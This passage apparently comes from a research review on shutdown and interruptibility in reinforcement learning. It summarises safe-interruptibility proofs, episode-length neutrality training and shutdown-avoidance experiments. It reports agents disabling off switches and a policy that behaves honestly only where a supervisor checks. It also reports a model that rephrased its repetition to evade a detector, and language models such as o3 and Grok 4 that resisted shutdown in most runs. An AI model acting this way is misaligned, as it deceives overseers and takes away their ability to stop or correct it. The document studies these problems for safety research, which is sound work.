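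The model that Opus 5 had trained also solved more of the 117 held-out problems, 79 compared with 40 before training. If the turn counts come from the same problems, it used about 44 turns per solved problem, down from 57. By that measure it became more efficient, even though each attempt took longer.

On a separate set of 73 problems, each with a ten-minute limit, the trained model ran out of time on 17, while the untrained one never did. The trained model still solved 50, the most of any model compared, while the untrained one solved 32. The timeouts may mean the trained model had picked up wasteful habits, or that it kept working on hard problems where the untrained one would have given up.

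Episodes can also get longer even when nothing rewards length. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, which combined step scores with known answers, the model began to repeat itself in some correct answers until it reached the length limit. The grading program rewarded these answers for being correct, so the updates reinforced the repetition too. Training collapsed within five updates. When the researchers scored such answers as wrong, the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which their repetition detector missed.

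### How to tell a strategy from a side effect

Engineers could first check whether the extra turns achieve anything by saving the coding agent's files after every turn and running the tests on each version. The extra turns are useful if many problems go from unsolved to solved between turns 20 and 30, but not if the code already passed at turn 20. Engineers should compare the trained and untrained models on the same problems, because a model that has learned to solve harder problems will take more turns on average.

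An agent may take useless turns out of habit, or because it expects to be rewarded for them. Changing the reward during training, as Zhao and colleagues did, shows whether the reward causes the extra turns, but not what the trained agent expects.

To test whether an agent prolongs or ends episodes to get more reward, engineers could adapt the method that Højmark and colleagues used to detect reward-seeking. They would train two copies of the same agent on invented documents. One copy would learn that the grader rewards every turn, although the developers want short episodes, and the other would learn that the grader penalizes every turn, although the developers want long ones. Both copies would then get a task that is already finished, so that more turns could not improve the result.

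| What determines the length | Grader pays for turns, developers want short work | Grader charges for turns, developers want long work |
|---|---|---|
| The needs of the task | Stops | Stops |
| A habit of continuing | Continues | Continues |
| The developers' wishes | Stops | Continues |
| The expected reward | Continues | Stops |

Only an agent that uses length as a strategy for earning reward should produce the last row. A real agent may combine several of these motives, so engineers would have to repeat the test on many tasks. They would also have to check that both copies believed the documents.

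Researchers could change Road Runner so that a death on Level 1 leads straight to Level 2 instead of a replay, then run the agent without further training. If it still died at the same moment, it would be repeating a habit that had once earned it reward. Murphy's program, by contrast, worked out each move afresh, so it would have had no reason to pause in a version of Tetris where pausing lowered the numbers it was tracking.

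## Can a learner be made neutral about being stopped?

An agent that earns more by prolonging an episode also earns more by avoiding anyone who might stop it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 per step for sorting boxes indoors and 1 per step for carrying boxes outside. The step of going outside earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, sorting forever is worth 0.6/0.1 = 6 and going out to carry boxes is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot should go outside.

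However, it often rains, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. If this happens on half the robot's steps outside, going out is worth only about 5.2, even if the robot sorts boxes after each rescue, so it learns to stay in. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions have changed the task. Orseau and Armstrong expect that deleting the interrupted runs would introduce a bias too, as it did when a supervisor stopped failing episodes.

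### Taking over the robot's actions

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy instead of an event in its surroundings. When someone presses the button, the robot follows a substitute policy, such as "go indoors", and the training program records "go indoors" as the action taken. The policy it actually follows is a mixture:

followed policy = θI × substitute policy + (1 − θI) × own policy

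The number I, between 0 and 1, marks the situations in which the designers want to interrupt the agent, and θ caps the probability that an interruption takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy approaches the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it again, even as θ rises to 1.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) objects to the newspapers' name for this work, "Google's big red button", arguing that a kill switch is easy to install and that the hard part is training an agent not to avoid it.

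Whether a learner is safely interruptible depends on what it puts in its bootstrapped target. Two classic algorithms, which both learn the value Q(s, a) of each action, differ in one term:

Q-learning: target = r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

Sarsa: target = r + γQ(s′, a′) for the action a′ taken next

The warehouse robot's Q-learning target for going outside uses the best action available there, which is carrying boxes. An interruption adds a record of going indoors but doesn't lower the value of carrying, so carrying stays at 10 and going out stays at 9. Sarsa's target uses the action that came next, which half the time was the forced return. Its value for carrying falls to about 6.2 and its value for going out to 5.2, so the robot stays in.

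Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa with a small change to its target, replacing the action that came next with one drawn from the robot's own policy, as though nobody had intervened.

The proof requires the robot to keep trying every action in every state, which it can't do if a person always interrupts it in the same place. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ rise gradually. On its hundredth visit to a state, for example, the robot might try a random action 10% of the time and ignore the button 10% of the time, which leaves a 1% chance that it tries a random action without being interrupted. On the nth visit the chance is 1/n. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the robot never stops learning about any action. But early in training it sometimes ignores the button, which would be unacceptable if the button were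 there to prevent an accident.

The proof also assumes that the robot can reach any state from any other. This rules out permanent shutdown, so the result applies to a robot that someone carries indoors and restarts, but not to one that someone scraps.

### Learners that adapt to being overruled

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study a broader class of problems, in which the action carried out may differ from the one the policy chose, for example because a supervisor blocked it or a robot's motor is damaged. They call these problems modified-action Markov decision processes.

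In one test, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. It can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In simulation, honesty earns 0 and the exploit earns 1. In reality, they earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would use the exploit, she makes the agent abort, for a reward of −3. To ensure exploration, 10% of the time the agent lands in the setting it didn't choose.

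The researchers trained each learner 100 times and got the same policy every time. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the test:

| Learner | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Sarsa, own next action | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Sarsa, actual next action | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
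| Evolution strategies | Reality | Behaves honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

The first two learners ignore the supervisor, so she catches them repeatedly. Ordinary Sarsa takes her into account when it looks ahead, and avoids the setting she controls. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a whole policy and keep those that earn more, find the policy with the highest reward. That policy behaves well only where the supervisor checks. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the learners with the lowest scores may be the most desirable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

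Langlois and Everitt also reran two small tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike and colleagues, 2017). In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. The repaired Sarsa became somewhat more likely to disable the switch late in training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to instability.

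A learner that ignores changes to its actions also ignores harmful ones. Designers can get the right behaviour in both tasks by choosing which action the program records. In the off-switch task, they should record the action carried out. In the whisky task, they should record the action the learner chose, so that it treats the effects of drunkenness as part of the environment and learns to avoid them.

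In Leike and colleagues' experiments, Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed shutdown, but A2C learned to resist it. The result was an early warning about more powerful methods. A2C is a policy gradient method, like most reinforcement learning for language models. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether methods that search for a policy directly could be made safely interruptible.

### An agent that plans around interruptions

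Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions out of the learner's value estimates, but it does not protect against an agent that knows about them and plans accordingly. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a task for an agent with γ = 0.5. The agent can stay in one room and earn 0.9 per step, for a value of 1.8, or keep visiting a second room and earn 1 per step, for a value of 2. If a person takes over in the second room, the agent earns 0 for that step.

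If she takes over at least half the time, the second plan is worth at most

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5² × 2 = 1.75

An agent that plans for the highest reward under these interruptions stays in the first room, where nobody ever interrupts it, so it has no reason to change its plan. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes more generally that an agent whose decisions someone may override usually does worse if it ignores what it knows about the override.

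Orseau and Armstrong also show that an agent can plan and still be safely interruptible, in a weaker sense that allows occasional lapses. Their agent is an ideal one, too demanding for any real computer, that can plan in any deterministic environment a program could generate. Its models describe only the environment, and the setup treats interruptions as part of the agent, so its plans leave them out. But a language model can learn about its off switch by reading about it, and changing the target in a training update would not keep that knowledge out of its plans.

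Sometimes the agent should plan for the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that is interrupted for an hour every night at 2 a.m. It shouldn't resist, but it should avoid leaving a job half done. They expect this case to require a different solution.

### When the designer wants the agent to avoid stops

A passenger who stops a self-driving car because its driving frightens her gives it useful information. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, train agents to learn from such stops and avoid them. They assume that each action has a hidden cost to an observer, and that the costs add up until she loses patience. The probability that she ends the episode at a given step is

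1/(1 + e^−(C − b))

where C is the total cost so far and b measures her patience. With b = 5, the probability is 0.7% if there have been no costs, 12% after costs of 3, and 50% after costs of 5. Good driving can have a negative cost, which makes up for earlier mistakes.

The agent doesn't observe the costs, so it infers them from which steps end in a stop and which don't. If the car often changes lanes abruptly and the passenger rarely stops it, abrupt lane changes probably have a low cost for her. TermPG trains three neural networks to estimate the costs and uses the lowest estimate, so that the agent doesn't become too cautious about actions it has rarely tried. It also gives the agent a running total of recent costs and discounts future rewards by the estimated probability that the episode will continue. In the example, after costs totaling 3, the discount factor for the next step would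 be 0.88.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this in a driving game that rewards overtaking. In one version, the simulated passenger dislikes it when the car collects coins. In the other, a model imitates the decisions of five people who had watched recorded driving and stopped it when they felt "continual discomfort". The scores are the average reward per episode over five training runs, without any penalties:

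| Method | Passenger dislikes coins | Imitated human stops |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ignores the cause of stops | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Fixed penalty for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| TermPG, with estimated costs also subtracted from the reward | 6.0 | 11.8 |

TermPG clearly beat the simpler methods in the first version. In the second, its lead over a fixed penalty was smaller than the variation between runs. It gained a lot there only when the researchers also subtracted the estimated costs. Without the changing discount factor, TermPG's scores fell to 6.9 and 5.9. It also did well in four small video games with invented costs. In Breakout, for example, it scored 8.2, compared with 1.4 for the best method that didn't estimate costs.

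Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding stops and collecting reward are compatible goals, because an agent that lasts longer collects more. The goals are compatible in their game because the car can avoid a stop only by driving in a way the passenger accepts. If the car could also lock the passenger's stop button, doing so would prolong the episode just as well. The Road Runner agent similarly gained by getting around its overseer.

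Designers should only teach an agent to avoid stops if they would be happy with every way it could do so. The reason for a stop also matters. If a frightened passenger stops the car, that is evidence about its driving, but a robot stopped because of rain may have been carrying boxes well or badly.

### Rewarding variety in episode length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference about how long their episodes last. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) let the agent choose the length of an episode and reward it for varying its choice. Fixed-length episodes would not produce this neutrality, since an agent that never influences an episode's length in training learns nothing about how to behave when it can.

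On a behavioural definition of preference, an agent prefers one outcome to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. The aim is an agent that has preferences between episodes of the same length but none between episodes of different lengths. For example, it might always collect three coins instead of two in a ten-step episode, but choose at random between a ten-step episode and a twenty-step one.

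In their experiments, an agent moves around a small grid collecting coins. An episode ends after a few steps unless the agent presses a button that delays the ending. The agent plays a series of episodes on the same grid. In the ith episode, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

N is the number of times the agent has already chosen this episode's length in the series, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected in an episode of that length. λ lies between 0 and 1, so the reward shrinks as N grows.

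Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects the most it can, so that c/m is 1. If it has chosen the long episode every time so far, its next choice earns:

| Episode | Long again | Short |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.17 |

The agent would earn the most by alternating, but it can't remember earlier episodes or tell which one it is in, so its best policy is to choose at random each time, with equal probabilities. Over 64 episodes, an agent that always chooses the long episode earns about 19, and one that chooses at random earns about 67 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected reward over a series of episodes chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible at each length.

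Thornley and colleagues don't train the agent to prefer short episodes, because an agent with that preference might misbehave to get itself shut down, like the suicidal agents that Martin and colleagues considered.

Each agent gets two scores, one for usefulness and one for neutrality. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, which for two lengths is 1 if it chooses them equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. On the main grid, ten agents trained with the new reward averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. Ten trained on coins alone averaged 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness, and nearly always delayed the ending. The new reward required little or no extra training, because the agent learned about both coins and lengths from every episode.

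Outside a gridworld, engineers may not know m, the most an agent could have achieved, so Thornley and colleagues left it out in another test and varied the value of one of two coins. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when that coin was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other. A score of 0.5 is a weak standard, since an agent that chooses one of two episode lengths 89% of the time reaches it. Thornley and colleagues suggest that a rough estimate of m would be enough, and that larger errors would be acceptable with a lower λ.

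### From one grid to language models

The first agents learned a separate table of choices for each grid, so the experiments could not show whether neutrality carries over to new situations. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with PPO and A2C on 976 grids and tested them on 200 with new layouts. On the new grids, agents trained on coins alone had a neutrality of 0.00, while those trained with the new reward scored 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C. On a single grid with two lengths, an agent would score 0.75 if it chose one length about 79% of the time.

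The neutral agents also scored higher for usefulness on the new grids, at 0.74 with both PPO and A2C, while ordinary agents trained on coins alone scored 0.67 with PPO and 0.64 with A2C. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices kept the neutral agents from memorising those grids.

The researchers then fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. Each prompt offered five options, such as pressing the button and collecting the larger coin. On 1,000 new prompts with larger coin values, the neutral model chose the best long option 436 times, the best short option 564 times, and the others never. The model trained on coins alone chose the best long option every time. A post also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes the same kind of training on two larger models, Qwen3-8B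 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

In a test closer to shutdown, 100 prompts gave the model the option to influence a human overseer, which would raise its expected reward but reduce oversight. The alternative kept the oversight and earned more reward for any given episode length. The ordinary model influenced the overseer 91% of the time, and the neutral model did so 47% of the time.

This is a large drop, but choosing between the two options at random would produce about the same result. Under the theory, an agent should always choose the alternative here, because the alternative earns more at each length. The result therefore shows that training changed the model's behaviour in a new kind of situation, but not that the model became neutral in the intended sense.

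### Does neutrality survive outside training?

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent can choose randomly between short and long episodes without also choosing randomly between allowing shutdown and resisting it. On the grid, each choice leads to an episode of known length. In the wider world, each action could lead to episodes of different lengths, each with some probability, and resisting shutdown usually means giving something up. They compare an agent that gives something up to change those probabilities to a person who decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it. If she cared which side came up, she could have chosen that side instead of tossing the coin.

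In the full theory, a neutral agent compares actions by what they would achieve at each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose a robot will collect 5 coins if someone shuts it down early and 20 if nobody does, and the chance of an early shutdown is 50%. For the price of one coin, it can tamper with the switch and cut that chance to 10%:

| | Early shutdown | No early shutdown | Expected coins | Sum over lengths |
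|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave the switch alone | 5 | 20 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Tamper | 4 | 19 | 17.5 | 23 |

An ordinary reward maximiser tampers with the switch because tampering yields 17.5 and leaving it alone yields 12.5. The neutral agent leaves the switch alone because its sum is 25 if it does so and 23 if it tampers. If tampering didn't reduce the agent's reward, both sums would be 25 and the theory would permit either choice. Thornley and colleagues therefore have to assume that resisting always means giving up something the agent cares about.

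The argument also assumes that an agent without a preference between two prospects will not give anything up to shift probability from one to the other. Thornley and colleagues call their case for this somewhat speculative. They plan to test it by adding chance to the gridworlds, for example with buttons that delay shutdown only some of the time. Cullen and colleagues also leave such tests to future work, so whether agents that choose randomly on a grid would also leave an off switch alone remains untested.

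Neutrality is meant as a second line of defence, in case an agent learns the wrong goals. But whatever makes training instil the wrong goals might also stop it from instilling neutrality. Thornley and colleagues answer that neutrality should be easier to teach, because a program can measure an episode's length exactly, whereas people often struggle to judge whether an agent did what they wanted. Neutrality is also a simple rule, which may help it carry over to new situations. The neutral agents' scores on the new grids give this some support, but those grids were very similar to the training grids.

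### Is neutrality worth its cost?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a longer episode is often better for everyone. If an agent can collect 1 coin in a short episode and 100 in a long one, a neutral agent collects 50.5 on average, while an agent that always presses the button to lengthen the episode collects 100. Both have perfect usefulness scores, because usefulness compares the coins collected only with those available at the chosen length. The neutral agent's loss grows without limit as the long episode becomes more valuable.

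Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not she goes to jail, she will be better off not paying her taxes. She ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. The robot with the switch makes the same mistake when its battery is running low. Suppose an empty battery counts as a shutdown, and recharging costs one coin and cuts the chance of an early shutdown from 50% to 10%. These numbers are the same as for tampering, so the neutral robot doesn't recharge unless its designers reward it for doing so.

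Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning. They chose it because an agent that always takes the longer episode has a preference that could lead it to resist shutdown. They also expect the loss to be smaller in the wider world, where a neutral agent would act like someone who is certain she can't change when she'll die but still has plenty of reasons to work well. They haven't yet measured how much such an agent would achieve.

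Thorstad also doubts that the danger justifies the drawbacks. An agent that cares about people's wishes may well prefer to continue, but change its mind when asked to stop. The evidence from language models is mixed. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 models, partway through a set of mathematics problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%. In a follow-up, Rajamanoharan and Nanda explained to three models how to comply, and the resistance disappeared.

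Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions. But the tests used mathematics problems, and nothing harmful depended on their outcome. A model that stops when clearly told to in that setting might not do so when it would lose more by stopping. If clear instructions keep working as models become more capable, neutrality would sacrifice performance for little benefit, but Thornley and colleagues designed it for the case where such instructions fail.
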